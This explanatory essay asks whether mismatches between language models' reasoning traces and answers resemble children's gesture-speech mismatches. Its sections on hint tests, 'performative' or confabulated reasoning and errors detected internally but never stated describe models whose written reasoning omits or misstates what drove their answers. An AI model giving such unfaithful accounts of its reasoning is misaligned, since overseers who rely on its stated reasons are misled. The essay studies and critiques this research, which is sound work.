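Goldin-Meadow and others describe gesture and speech as parts of one integrated system. Critics find this hard to reconcile with mismatches, because an integrated system should not contain two contradictory ideas about the same problem.

As a possible answer, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues had already suggested that a child has one set of ideas, some of which can be expressed in both speech and gesture and some only in gesture. Suppose a child knows three procedures but can put only two into words, and picks one of the three at random. If the child can put it into words, speech and gesture match. If not, the child gestures it but has to talk about another procedure, which produces a mismatch. Speech and gesture should therefore match in four out of six explanations.

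If speech and gesture instead drew on separate sets of ideas, they would match only by chance. The child would independently pick one of three procedures to gesture and one of two to say. The probability of picking the same one is 2 × (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/3, so on average two out of six explanations would match.

The researchers made both calculations for each of the 58 children. Assuming a single set of ideas, they predicted that 38 children would mostly produce mismatches. Assuming separate sets, they predicted 48. The actual number was 35. This is a reasonable reply to the critics, because a single system can contain several ideas that the child has not yet reconciled. It would be more convincing if the researchers had predicted matches in new explanations, because they worked out which procedures each child knew from the same six explanations whose matches they then predicted.

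Coding errors can also turn a match into a mismatch, if a researcher misreads a gesture or misses something in the speech. In the chemistry study, two coders agreed on 82% of the gesture strategies and 91% of the spoken ones, and almost a third of the initial explanations with gestures could not be coded for gesture at all. Random errors would normally hide a link with learning rather than create one. A more serious concern is that researchers count mismatches differently. Pine and colleagues classed a child as mismatching after only one mismatch, and the result of the 1988 equivalence study depended on the counting rule.

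Pine and colleagues also found mismatches at every level of understanding. Based on the theory, they had expected mismatches to be most common among children moving between two levels. But at one of the two transitional levels, children who did not mismatch outnumbered those who did by three to one. Some of the groups were small, but in this study mismatches predicted improvement without clearly marking a transitional stage.

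*The effects of gesture and action training on the retention of math equivalence*, published more than thirty years after the first experiments, still calls for larger samples and for a comparison with a second test of what children know before the lesson. I would put more weight on the basic prediction, which has held up in several subjects and in a second laboratory, than on any one explanation of it.

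### What would have to be true of a model?

The best-supported explanation is that the child can express a useful idea in one channel but not yet in the other. Researchers would need to establish three things to draw the same conclusion about a language model.

For mismatch to predict learning in a model, its stated reasoning and behaviour would need to be partly independent. If one copied the other, they could never disagree, and if they were unrelated, any disagreement would be due to chance. In children, some procedures appeared repeatedly in gesture but never in speech. A model should show a similar pattern across many problems, because a single contradictory response could just be an error.

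The channel that is ahead would also need to contain a correct idea, or at least a useful part of the solution. In the chemistry study, irrelevant ideas expressed only in gesture did not predict learning. A count of all contradictions would mix useful mismatches with plain confusion.

Finally, researchers would have to measure the mismatch, train the model further and then test what it had learned. This is harder if the model's answers are ahead of its stated reasoning. The mismatching children expressed correct ideas in gesture while their answers were still wrong, so researchers could test whether the mismatch predicted better answers later. A model that gives the right answer after faulty steps can already do that problem, so the later test would have to measure something else, such as whether it can solve a new kind of problem.

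## Which parts of a model's output correspond to speech and gesture?

Researchers have compared several pairs of channels, because no part of a language model's output corresponds exactly to gesture. For a pair to work like speech and gesture, the two channels should be partly independent, and one should be able to contain a useful idea that the other lacks.

| Pair of channels | What a mismatch would be | Main difference from speech and gesture |
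|---|---|---|
| Written steps and final answer | The steps lead to one answer and the model gives another | The answer comes after the steps and may copy them |
| Thinking text and the answer shown to the user | The two texts convey different information | The visible answer is often too short to explain anything |
| Stated reasons and the cue that changed the answer | The reasons never mention the cue | Nobody can detect the cue's effect from one response |
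| Internal activations and text | The activations point to an answer that is not yet in the text | The text may contain the same answer a little later |

### One channel after the other

The main movement of a gesture tends to start before or with the related words and usually overlaps them, according to research summarised in *Early or synchronized gestures facilitate speech recall*. A model writes its reasoning trace first, and the whole trace is part of its input when it generates the answer. An answer that agrees with the trace may therefore just copy its last line. Children's speech and gestures are not fully independent either. *Asymmetric Dynamic Attunement of Speech and Gestures* describes them as coupled and mostly well aligned. But children don't have a finished spoken explanation to copy from when they gesture.

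To test whether an answer depends on the reasoning, researchers have to prevent this copying. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) cuts the trace off before any comment on the final answer. It then uses another model, GPT-5, to make small edits, such as adding a negation, so that the steps imply the opposite answer without stating it.

The order of solving and explaining also differs. In the equivalence studies, children solved a problem and then explained their answer in speech and gesture, so both channels were explanations, and the answer was separate from them. Comparing a model's trace with its answer is more like comparing the procedure a child described aloud with the number the child wrote in the blank.

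A model's final answer usually contains less information than a gesture. If a model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the letter does not show which method the model used. The equivalence problems partly avoid this because the two common wrong procedures give different answers. Researchers could design problems for models in the same way, so that a wrong answer indicates the method behind it.

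### Written steps and final answer

To measure this kind of mismatch, researchers need to work out which answer the steps support. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. It used GPT-5 to extract the reasoning's conclusion and the final answer, then judge whether the two meant the same thing. After RLVR, one model with 7 billion weights was inconsistent in 8% to 16% of its responses, depending on the test set. A model with 2 billion weights was inconsistent in 100% of its responses to a set of visual puzzles, although about half of its answers were right.

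Some of the smaller model's inconsistent responses may not have been contradictions. Cao and colleagues also counted a response as inconsistent if they could find no conclusion in the reasoning, and they note that small models may write incomplete or empty reasoning. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) separates these cases. In a "reasoning reversal", the reasoning reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another, while "perfunctory reasoning" is too thin to have produced the answer. A reversal is much closer than perfunctory reasoning to a child saying "three" while holding up two fingers.

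Even a wrong trace followed by a right answer is not necessarily a mismatch between the two. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial word problems, for which a program can check every step. On problems with 15 operations, the most in the training data, 0.5% of right answers came with an invalid trace. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376).

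In nearly half of those 750 responses, the program could not parse the trace. In most of the others, a step used the wrong quantity. Puduppully and colleagues illustrate this error with a problem in which each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands is invalid, but it still reaches the right total because both are 21. The answer follows from the steps, so the response contains no second idea. *Beg to Differ* (2025) avoids confusing an invalid trace with a mismatch between trace and answer by classifying responses on whether the answer is correct and whether the trace supports it.

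Some of the right answers are also luck. The arithmetic is modulo 23, and any product that includes a zero is zero, so always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time. If nearly all the wrong answers also followed invalid traces, about 30% of the invalid traces on the hardest problems led to a right answer. That is twice the rate for always answering 0, so luck probably doesn't explain all of them.

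Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces taken from unrelated problems. These models learned to write irrelevant traces, none of them valid, but still solved 82% of problems within the training range, compared with 88% for models that learned to answer without any trace. Their answers evidently did not depend on a correct derivation in the trace. The trace and the answer constantly disagree in these models, but a trace about another problem contains no useful idea for solving the current one, so the mismatch doesn't indicate whether the model is ready to learn.

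When a model has learned from sensible traces, its reasoning and final answer may look more closely tied than they are. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tested four models on two sets of maths problems. At most 1.9% of ordinary responses combined a wrong conclusion in the reasoning with a right final answer. The researchers then planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of the reasoning and let the model continue. On grade-school problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models they tested combined wrong reasoning with a right answer in 55% to 78% of responses.

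In one case, the error led to $20 in the reasoning, but the model gave the correct answer, $18. Memorised answers are unlikely to fully explain the pattern, because it also appeared on newly written problems. The models were not simply solving the original question again, since the pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models can detect an error internally without mentioning it.

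This is good evidence that the answer can be partly independent of the trace, even if the two almost always agree in ordinary use. But the researchers created these mismatches, so they are weaker evidence about mismatches that arise spontaneously, just as gestures chosen by an experimenter are weaker evidence about spontaneous gestures.

The opposite mismatch, correct steps with a wrong answer, can also occur without any editing. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave models true-or-false logic problems with both familiar and invented operators. On chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, got 31 of 450 problems wrong, each time after correct steps. When the researchers showed Claude those traces in new conversations and asked for the value computed in the last step, it gave the correct value every time.

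These errors don't look like signs of a skill the model was still acquiring. On longer chains of eight to ten operations, its accuracy was at least 97.5% for every group of operators. In a further test with seven operations, the model made 34 errors, and in all of them it worked out "True" and then answered "False", so it seems to have had a bias towards answering "False".

### Thinking text and the visible answer

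Many reasoning models write a long thinking text, then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 12 open-weight models. Each of 498 multiple-choice questions came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer from a supposedly stolen answer key. Young kept the 10,506 responses in which the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested, then searched both the thinking text and the user-facing answer for keywords such as "professor" and "stolen".

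| | Visible answer mentions the hint | Visible answer does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking text mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Thinking text does not mention it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The thinking text and the visible answer differed in about 56% of cases, nearly always because only the thinking text mentioned the hint. The share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the thinking text ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It was 39% when the hint was a professor's opinion, which models often mentioned in the visible answer, and 63% when the hint came from unauthorised access to the answers.

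Most of these differences seem to be omissions. Young read more than 60 of the responses and found that the visible answer in the models with high rates was usually a single letter. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* counts a single letter as consistent if it follows from the reasoning. Similarly, the equivalence studies did not count it as a mismatch when a child spoke without gesturing. The 55.4% is therefore not comparable to a rate of gesture-speech mismatches.

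Length probably adds to the difference, because the thinking texts typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens, and some of Young's keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", can easily appear in such a long text for other reasons. Young also checked whether mentions of the hint in the two texts were independent. If they had been, about 6,194 responses would have mentioned the hint only in the thinking text, but 5,820 did. A visible answer was more likely to mention the hint if the thinking text did, as one would expect when the model writes one after the other.

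A few responses contain two incompatible ideas. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out in its thinking text that option A was correct, noted that the supposed answer key in the hint listed C, and answered C. The thinking text was ahead of the answer, but only because the model followed the hint on a problem it could already solve. In another case, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text supported option B, while its visible answer gave a new medical argument for option D, the wrong answer in the hint. This argument was a second idea, but it would not help the model learn the right answer.

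### Stated reasons and the cue that changed the answer

In 11.8% of Young's cases, neither text mentioned the hint. The stated reasons can then look perfectly coherent, although something else may have determined the answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many such failures are difficult or impossible to detect without comparing a model's responses to related inputs. They score a pair of prompts, x₁ and x₂, and the responses to them, y₁ and y₂, with

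φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1.

In a test of whether a user's opinion sways a model, R is true if the two prompts differ only in that opinion, and S is true if the two responses mean the same thing. The bracket is 0 if R is true and S is false, and 1 otherwise. The score is therefore 0 if the model gives equivalent responses and −1 if its response changes with the opinion.

A psychologist can code a gesture-speech mismatch from a single explanation, but showing that a hint changed a model's answer requires comparing its answers with and without the hint. Young counted every response with the hinted wrong answer as influenced by the hint, which would include some cases where the model would have chosen that answer anyway.

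The hint is also a poor counterpart to the useful idea in a child's gesture, because the experimenter supplies it. A model that follows a false hint has picked up something about the prompt rather than the problem. Hint tests can still help track how a model's stated reasons change between training stages.

### Internal activations and text

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They exist at the same time as the text, so the timing of the two most closely matches that of gesture and speech, but activations are hard to interpret.

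Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each written step, they used a method called the logit lens, which applies the network's final output stage to its activations at an earlier layer. This gives a probability for every possible next token. If the token for the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, they treated the model as internally committed to it. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. Their measure of alignment was

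alignment = steps on which both checks give the same result ÷ all steps.

The average alignment was 61.9%. This is not very high, since two unrelated yes-or-no signals would agree half the time if each were "yes" on half of the steps. Alignment also varied widely between tasks. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was 4.4% on a planning task and 89.7% on a set of knowledge questions.

Li and colleagues classified 58.0% of the roughly 168,000 mismatch events as "confabulated steps". They interpret these as cases where the model's answer is already fixed, but its text continues as if the answer were still being worked out. The next most common type, at 19.9%, was a large change in the internal probability with no corresponding change in whether the text had stated the answer.

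The rule for identifying confabulated steps is broader than that interpretation. It requires only that the two checks disagree and that the probability change by less than 0.02 between steps. So a step would also qualify if the text already contained the right answer while the internal probability stayed steady below 0.3, which could happen when a trace mentions the right option only to consider it.

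Other tests do suggest that much of this text contributes little to the answer. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps that met only this definition, accuracy barely changed. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when a trace was cut off at such a step than when it was cut off at a random step.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured a model's commitment to its own final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict the final answer from part of the trace. They also interrupted the model to make it answer early, and had a second model read the trace so far and report whether the trace had reached an answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe could usually predict the answer long before the second model could. In 215 of 522 MMLU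 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved at nearly the same rate. The gap for DeepSeek-R1 was therefore largest on the easier questions. Children showed the opposite pattern. They produced mismatches on the concept they were still learning, not on the one they had mastered. A large gap between activations and text may therefore be a sign that the model already has the ability.

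Difficulty does not fully explain low alignment, however. In Li and colleagues' experiments, alignment was lowest on the planning task, where models got almost nothing right without written reasoning but more than 94% right with it.

This pair can meet the second condition, since the activations can contain a correct answer that is missing from the text. But the answer often appears in the text a few steps later, whereas the mismatching children expressed some procedures only in gesture. A closer counterpart would be a method that researchers could repeatedly decode from a model's activations but that never appeared in its traces.

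### Comparing a model with itself

The results above all come from models that had finished training, although Cao and colleagues also tested copies from earlier stages. Finished models still produce mismatches, so a mismatch alone cannot show that a model is acquiring an ability. For example, one of the DeepSeek-R1 models that Li and colleagues tested had already mastered the planning problems, solving 98.3% of them, but its alignment was only 32.9%.

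There is no single normal rate of mismatch to compare a new model with. In ordinary maths responses, Phan and colleagues found a wrong conclusion followed by a right answer less than 2% of the time, while Li and colleagues' internal measure did not match the text on 38% of steps. These figures measure different things, and a model could score high on one and low on the other.

A change from a model's own usual rate would be more informative, but it would have to be measured over many responses because individual mismatches are not very stable. Rao and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 4 on the seven-operation problems with three levels of randomness in its choice of tokens. The overall rate of correct steps with a wrong answer stayed close to 6%, but fewer than half of the 31 earlier errors recurred at the original setting.

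The questions also have to be the same at every checkpoint. The rise from 0.5% to 31.6% in the experiments by Puduppully and colleagues came from giving one finished model longer problems. If researchers had used harder problems at later checkpoints, they could have mistaken the same rise for an effect of learning.

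## Does the gap open and close as a small model learns to reason?

In October 2025, Pengmei and colleagues published experiments that followed small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from the start of their training. While these models were learning to compare and sort, many of their right answers came with wrong traces, and this gap later closed. The pattern resembles that of the children who mismatched while they were learning equivalence and stopped once they had learned it, but the resemblance is weaker than it looks because much of the models' pattern could come from how the researchers scored the answers and traces.

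### Combining facts about unfamiliar entities

For the comparing and sorting tasks, the researchers invented 1,000 entities and gave each one a value for each of 20 attributes. For example, Alice's height might be 65, Bob's 72 and Chloe's 68. The models received each entity, attribute and value as a separate token, with no English text. The researchers trained each 12-layer model from random weights on one of four tasks, for up to 200,000 steps.

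| Task | Example question | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing | Who is tallest: Alice, Bob or Chloe? | 65, 72, 68 | Bob |
| Sorting | Put Alice, Bob and Chloe in order of height | Alice 65, Bob 72, Chloe 68 | Alice, Chloe, Bob |
| Intersecting | Which entity meets both of these conditions? | A list of the entities that meet each condition | The one entity on both lists |
| Chaining | In which country is Alice's employer based? | Her company, then its city | The country |

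Every model's training data included all the individual facts, but the examples that combined facts covered only 90% of the entities. The test questions covered the other 10%, so memorised answers would not help. For example, the training data might include Bob's height many times but never a comparison with anyone else's.

The researchers varied the difficulty by changing how many entities, conditions or links each question involved. They also varied the data ratio, the number of practice questions per individual fact, from 3.6 to 12.6. For each task, they trained some models to give only the answer and others to write a trace first. At the highest data ratio, the models ended with these accuracies on the unfamiliar entities:

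| Task | Right answers, no trace | Right answers after a trace | Right traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare three entities | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Sort three entities | 18% | 92% | 99% |
| Sort four entities | 4% | 83% | 98% |
| Chain two facts | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Intersect two conditions | 0% | 1% | 100% |

All of these models answered every question correctly for the entities they had practised with. The low scores are therefore failures to generalise, as in the long middle stretch of grokking. Writing a trace helped only a little with comparing, but models could hardly sort or chain without one. With a trace, they learned chaining within 3,000 training steps.

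No model learned intersecting. The models listed the entities that met each condition but failed to pick the one that appeared on every list. Pengmei and colleagues tried other layouts, including one in which the trace also had to summarise the entities the lists shared, but accuracy never rose above 7%.

### Three phases

To measure the gap at each checkpoint, the researchers calculate two accuracies. A is the share of questions with a right answer, whatever the trace contains. F, for "full sequence", is the share with both a right answer and a right trace. The gap is

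G = A − F.

G therefore measures how often a right answer comes with a wrong trace.

Early in training, G is near zero because the model gets almost nothing right. G rises to a peak while the model is learning to answer, then shrinks late in training as correct answers increasingly come with correct traces. Pengmei and colleagues found this pattern in both comparing and sorting, and the gap was larger in sorting. They conclude that the model finds a shortcut to the answer before it learns to follow the procedure, and they suggest training for longer so that its answers and traces can come to match.

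Harder questions made the gap peak higher and take longer to close. More surprisingly, in the comparing task, a higher data ratio generally made models learn sooner, but it also made the gap larger.

This may be because the models had less practice with the facts they needed for the test traces. Facts about the test entities appeared only individually, never in practice questions. If training drew on all examples equally, these facts made up about 2.2% of the examples at the lowest ratio and 0.7% at the highest. A model could then become good at comparing values while still misremembering some of those it had to write. When the question asked for the highest value, estimated final accuracy also fell slightly between the middle and highest ratios, from 96% to 95% with three entities and from 93% to 90% with five, which would fit this explanation.

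### How two learning curves make a hump

The researchers describe each model's progress with an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve:

A(t) = L / (1 + e^(−s(log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀)))

Here, t is the number of training steps and L is the ceiling that accuracy eventually approaches. The take-off point, t₀, is the step at which accuracy reaches half the ceiling, and the slope, s, sets how steep the curve is. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, going from 10,000 to 20,000 steps counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. With a slope of 6, accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% of the ceiling as the number of steps grows about 5.4-fold.

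The idea comes from chemistry, where some reactions speed up as their product accumulates. But that process gives a logistic curve in the number of steps, while Pengmei and colleagues use the logarithm of that number because it fits their data well. Their formula is a convenient description that doesn't explain why the models learn this way.

The fitted curve can also mislead when training stops too early. For sorting three entities at the highest data ratio, the fitted ceiling was 90.6%, the slope 6.45 and the take-off 55,000 steps. For sorting five entities at the lowest ratio, the fitted take-off was 200,000 steps, when training ended. On that curve, the model was then only halfway to its ceiling of 74%, so the ceiling is an extrapolation. One of the fitted ceilings for comparing without a trace was 105%, which is impossible.

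The published fits give one curve for each setting, but measuring a gap requires two. This example uses invented values close to those for sorting three entities. Both curves have a ceiling of 0.9 and a slope of 6. Curve A takes off at 50,000 steps and curve F at 70,000. Each figure in the table is rounded separately.

| Training steps | A | F | G | Share of right answers with a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
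| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 58% |
| 30,000 | 0.188 | 0.089 | 0.099 | 53% |
| 60,000 | 0.555 | 0.361 | 0.194 | 35% |
| 100,000 | 0.773 | 0.645 | 0.128 | 17% |
| 200,000 | 0.876 | 0.845 | 0.031 | 4% |

G goes from about 0.01 to 0.19 and back to 0.03, which gives all three phases. The example assumes nothing about shortcuts, only that F is later than A. For two curves with the same ceiling and slope, the height of the peak is

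L × tanh(s × d / 4),

where d is the difference between the two take-off points in log₁₀ steps. In this example, if F took off just 10% later than A, at 55,000 steps, G would still peak at 0.06. If F took off at 100,000 steps, the peak would be 0.38.

F counts only the right answers that also have a right trace, so it can equal A but never exceed it. If either curve lags, it has to be F. The finding that A rises before F is therefore weak evidence that answers come before reasoning.

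The last column of the table describes the same two curves but has no hump, because the share of right answers with a wrong trace is highest at the start and falls throughout. These mismatches seem to appear during learning when the researcher divides them by all responses, but to decline from the beginning when the researcher divides them only by the right answers.

The gap G also peaks late, at about 59,000 steps. By then accuracy A has reached 61% of its ceiling, so anyone tracking it would already know that the model was learning. At 10,000 steps, when a warning would be more useful, the gap is about eight responses in a thousand.

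### Do answers come before traces?

A fairer test compares the accuracy of the answers with that of the traces alone. Pengmei and colleagues report that the traces improved faster than the answers in both comparing and sorting. They take this to mean that the model uses shortcuts even when it has the knowledge for a proper solution.

But faster-improving traces also imply that the opposite mismatch, a wrong answer after a right trace, was more common. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 traces are right and 600 answers are right, with 500 responses right on both. Then 200 responses have a wrong answer after a right trace, and 100 have a right answer after a wrong trace. G counts only those 100. If the researcher scores each trace and answer as either right or wrong, wrong answers after right traces must be the more common mismatch whenever right traces outnumber right answers.

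Intersecting is the extreme case. With the simplest layout, nearly every response had a right trace and a wrong answer, yet G could not exceed 0.01 because only 1% of the answers were right. In children, a correct idea in gesture often came before correct answers, but these models did not go on to learn the task. The comparison is not exact, because the trace contained only the lists. The model still had to find the entity they shared, which it could not do.

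Results from the models trained without traces also cast doubt on the shortcut explanation. In questions about the tallest of three entities, at the highest data ratio, the model that wrote traces took off at 12,000 steps, when its fitted accuracy was about 47%. The model trained only on answers had a fitted accuracy of about 3% at that point and did not take off until 65,000 steps. If the early right answers came from a shortcut that bypassed the trace, the model that wrote traces must have learned that shortcut much sooner than the model trained only on answers. Learning to write the values might have helped it do so, but it seems more likely that the model used partly right traces to reach many of those early answers.

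The sorting results support the same conclusion. Models without traces could barely learn to sort, so a direct shortcut was evidently hard to find, yet the gap was larger in sorting than in comparing.

A closed gap doesn't show that the model works from its trace either, since G only tests consistency. The researchers also changed the network's internal state at one token and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. This test revealed a clear route from particular tokens to the answer in chaining, but no clear link between any one token and the answer when models wrote traces for comparing and sorting. Changing the state at one token may be too small an intervention, because a model can look up a value again from the entity named in the question.

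### Right answers after wrong traces

Some of the right answers in the gap could be guesses. A model may learn that the answer must be one of the three listed entities before it learns anything useful about their values. It would then be right a third of the time, and if all its traces were still wrong, G would be 0.33.

Some models seem to have reached this stage and stayed there. At the lowest data ratio, the fitted curves for models comparing five entities without a reasoning trace end at 20% or 21% accuracy, and picking one of the five at random would give 20%.

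However, guessing does not explain why the peak grew with difficulty. The chance of a lucky guess falls from 33% with three entities to 20% with five, so if lucky guesses caused the gap, it should have shrunk.

A model can also get the right answer by following a slightly wrong trace. In the comparing task, the trace is a list of values. Suppose a model writes heights of 65, 72 and 61 for Alice, Bob and Chloe, when Chloe's height is 68, and then answers "Bob". This response adds to G because one value is wrong, but the answer doesn't conflict with the trace, since Bob is the tallest there too.

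These near misses could produce a large gap. For example, a model might look up each of three values correctly 80% of the time, write a random value otherwise, and always name the entity with the highest value in its trace. If we ignore ties, it would answer correctly 82% of the time but get all three values right only 51% of the time. G would be about 0.30, even though every answer followed from the trace. With five entities and the same success rate for each value, G would be about 0.43.

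So the higher peak on harder questions counts against guessing, but near misses would produce it. Near misses can't be the whole explanation, because this imaginary model gets more answers right than traces, while in the real experiments the traces improved faster than the answers. The researchers could count the true contradictions by checking each answer against the values the model actually wrote.

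Part of the problem is that a single wrong token makes a response fail on F. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of measure can make abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the argument, noting that exact-match scores can jump while measures based on individual tokens change smoothly. The same reasoning applies during training. If a model gets each of five values right 80% of the time, independently, it gets the whole trace right 33% of the time. At 95% per value, that rises to 77%. F can therefore rise steeply late in training even when accuracy on the individual values has been improving steadily for a long time.

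A further problem with sorting is that A gives partial credit for each entity in the right place and F does not. Suppose a model writes a perfect trace for three entities but swaps the last two in its answer. It scores 0.33 towards A and 0 towards F. If it did this on every question, G would be 0.33 even though no answer was fully correct. With five entities and one swap, three of the five places would still be right, and G would be 0.60.

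Partial credit can therefore make a right trace with a wrong answer count as a wrong trace with a right answer. This may partly explain why the gap is larger in sorting and why it grows with difficulty there, but it cannot explain the gap in comparing, because the answer in that task is a single entity.

### Does more training always close the gap?

Training here scored both the trace and the answer, and a model that reproduces both perfectly must have no gap. The gap may not close if the model never masters the questions or if training rewards only the answer.

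The models that Puduppully and colleagues trained on artificial word problems are a good comparison, because they also had 12 layers and learned only from valid traces. All the problems in this table are longer than any in the models' training data.

| Operations in the problem | Training steps | A | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100,000 | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 0.874 | 0.839 | 0.035 |
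| 23 | 100,000 | 0.580 | 0.397 | 0.183 |
| 23 | 200,000 | 0.585 | 0.413 | 0.172 |

On the hardest problems, doubling the training made almost no difference to answer accuracy or the gap. The small changes in the table could be noise, since two runs of the same recipe differed by ten percentage points in answer accuracy on these problems. But the share of right answers with a valid trace was similar in all three runs, between 68% and 71%. A large gap can therefore persist when a model has nearly stopped improving, so a single high value of G does not show that a learning transition is under way.

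The opposite mismatch was also much less common in these models. On the hardest problems, 750 responses had a right answer after an invalid trace, and only 109 had a wrong answer after a valid one. Answers were right more often than traces were valid here, perhaps because a trace with 23 operations has many more places to go wrong than a list of three values. In 119 of the 750 responses, though, the trace contained a wrong value that a later step multiplied by zero, so the error didn't affect the answer.

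Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training traces recorded each step of a standard search algorithm, so a program could check the models' own traces against that algorithm. These models also found correct paths after invalid traces. When further training rewarded only correct solutions, accuracy rose without a consistent improvement in the traces. The narrowing of the gap that Pengmei and colleagues observed may therefore depend on training that also scores the trace.

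### A marker, but not yet a predictor

In comparing and sorting, G was larger during the learning transition than before or after it, so it marked the transition in these artificial tasks. It stayed near zero in intersecting, which the models never learned, but this was almost inevitable because almost none of the answers were right. The experiments used one size of transformer with no earlier training on ordinary text, and the researchers do not state how many runs they averaged.

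They also did not test whether G forecasts learning. They calculated it over all the test questions at each checkpoint, without checking whether the model next learned the questions with mismatches. Nor did they check whether, among runs with equal accuracy, those with larger gaps improved more afterwards. The size of the peak alone would be a poor guide, because the peak was higher both for harder questions, which models learned more slowly, and, in comparing, with more practice questions, which generally made them learn sooner.

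## Can the gap widen as training continues?

In the comparing and sorting experiments by Pengmei and colleagues, the gap closed late in training. But in two sets of experiments from 2026, the models' answers kept improving while depending less and less on the steps that were supposed to produce them.

### Two routes to one answer

Wang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers from random weights on short chains of arithmetic modulo 97, such as

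2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The first expression is the prompt, the second is the written step and the last number is the answer. The earlier example of an intervention test used the same chain. When a researcher edits the written step, only a model that works from that step changes its answer. Wang and colleagues call this kind of model "stepwise", and they call a model that works from the prompt "skip-step".

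The researchers put errors into the training data. The step noise is the probability that they replaced the first number in the written step with a random one. The prompt noise is the probability that they replaced one of the two numbers being multiplied. They never changed the final answer.

| Training example | Answer from the prompt | Answer from the step | Answer in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
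| No error: 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Error in the step: 2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19 | 96 | 21 | 96 |
| Error in the prompt: 5 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 | 26 | 96 | 96 |

In the main experiment, the step noise was 10% and the prompt noise was 1%. A model that relies on the step can therefore be right about 90% of the time, and one that relies on the prompt about 99% of the time. But the step is easier to use because it leaves only one operation to do.

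### Four phases

At each checkpoint, Wang and colleagues compared the model's answer probabilities with those of a perfect stepwise model, those of a perfect skip-step model, and an even spread over all 97 numbers. They describe four phases.

The model first learned the format, putting the operators and arrows in the right places within about 1,000 steps. It then became stepwise and reached about 90% accuracy. In the third, mixed phase, it used both the prompt and the step, giving the shared answer when they agreed and spreading its probability almost evenly over all the numbers when they conflicted. Accuracy stayed flat during this phase. Finally, the model became skip-step, and accuracy rose to about 99%.

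Training lowers the loss rather than optimising accuracy directly, so the mixed phase can be useful even if it does not seem to improve accuracy. The loss for each answer is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the answer in the data. A confident mistake adds a lot to the loss, so a model can lower its loss just by being less confident where it is likely to be wrong. A rough calculation for idealised models shows how much each phase lowers the loss. It assumes that the stepwise and skip-step models give their preferred answer a probability equal to how often it is correct, and spread the rest evenly over the other answers.

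| Phase | Accuracy | Average loss on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 90% | 0.8 |
| Mixed | 89% | 0.5 |
| Skip-step | 99% | 0.1 |

Moving from stepwise to mixed cuts the loss by more than a third without improving accuracy. This fits the real training runs, where most of the sharp drops in loss came close to a phase change. A plot of accuracy alone would have shown the last phase change but not the one before it.

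The change also opens a gap between trace and answer. A tenth of the steps in the training data are wrong, so a model that imitates the data should also write a wrong step about a tenth of the time in sampled output. In the stepwise phase, those wrong steps lead to wrong answers, so the two still agree. In the skip-step phase, the answers are right despite the wrong steps. The measure from the comparing and sorting experiments, answer accuracy minus the share of responses with both trace and answer right, should therefore grow from about zero to about 10 percentage points as accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, and nothing in the training would then close the gap.

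### A temporary rise in uncertainty

Wang and colleagues also tracked the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how spread out its probabilities are:

entropy = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all 97 possible answers. Entropy is 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one answer and about 4.6 if it assigns equal probability to all 97. Entropy fell early in training, rose as the model entered the mixed phase, and fell again as the model became skip-step.

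The researchers interpret the rise as a primitive form of self-verification, in which the model checks the step against the prompt. They found some support for this. Around the mixed phase, the model's internal states began to differ sharply between chains where the prompt and step agreed and chains where they conflicted. The difference later shrank.

This is the closest parallel so far to a child with two ideas about one problem. The model moves from one stable method to another, and the two methods conflict in between. But a mismatching child expresses both ideas, whereas this model spreads its probability over all 97 numbers when they conflict. At these noise levels, the best prediction for a conflicting chain would give about 91% to the prompt's answer and 8% to the step's. The spread shows that the model has detected a conflict, not that it is weighing two candidates.

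The rise in entropy is also slightly odd because the loss kept falling. If a model's confidence matches how often it is right, its average entropy equals its average loss, so the two should fall together. The model was probably too sure of its answers in the stepwise phase, when one step in ten was wrong.

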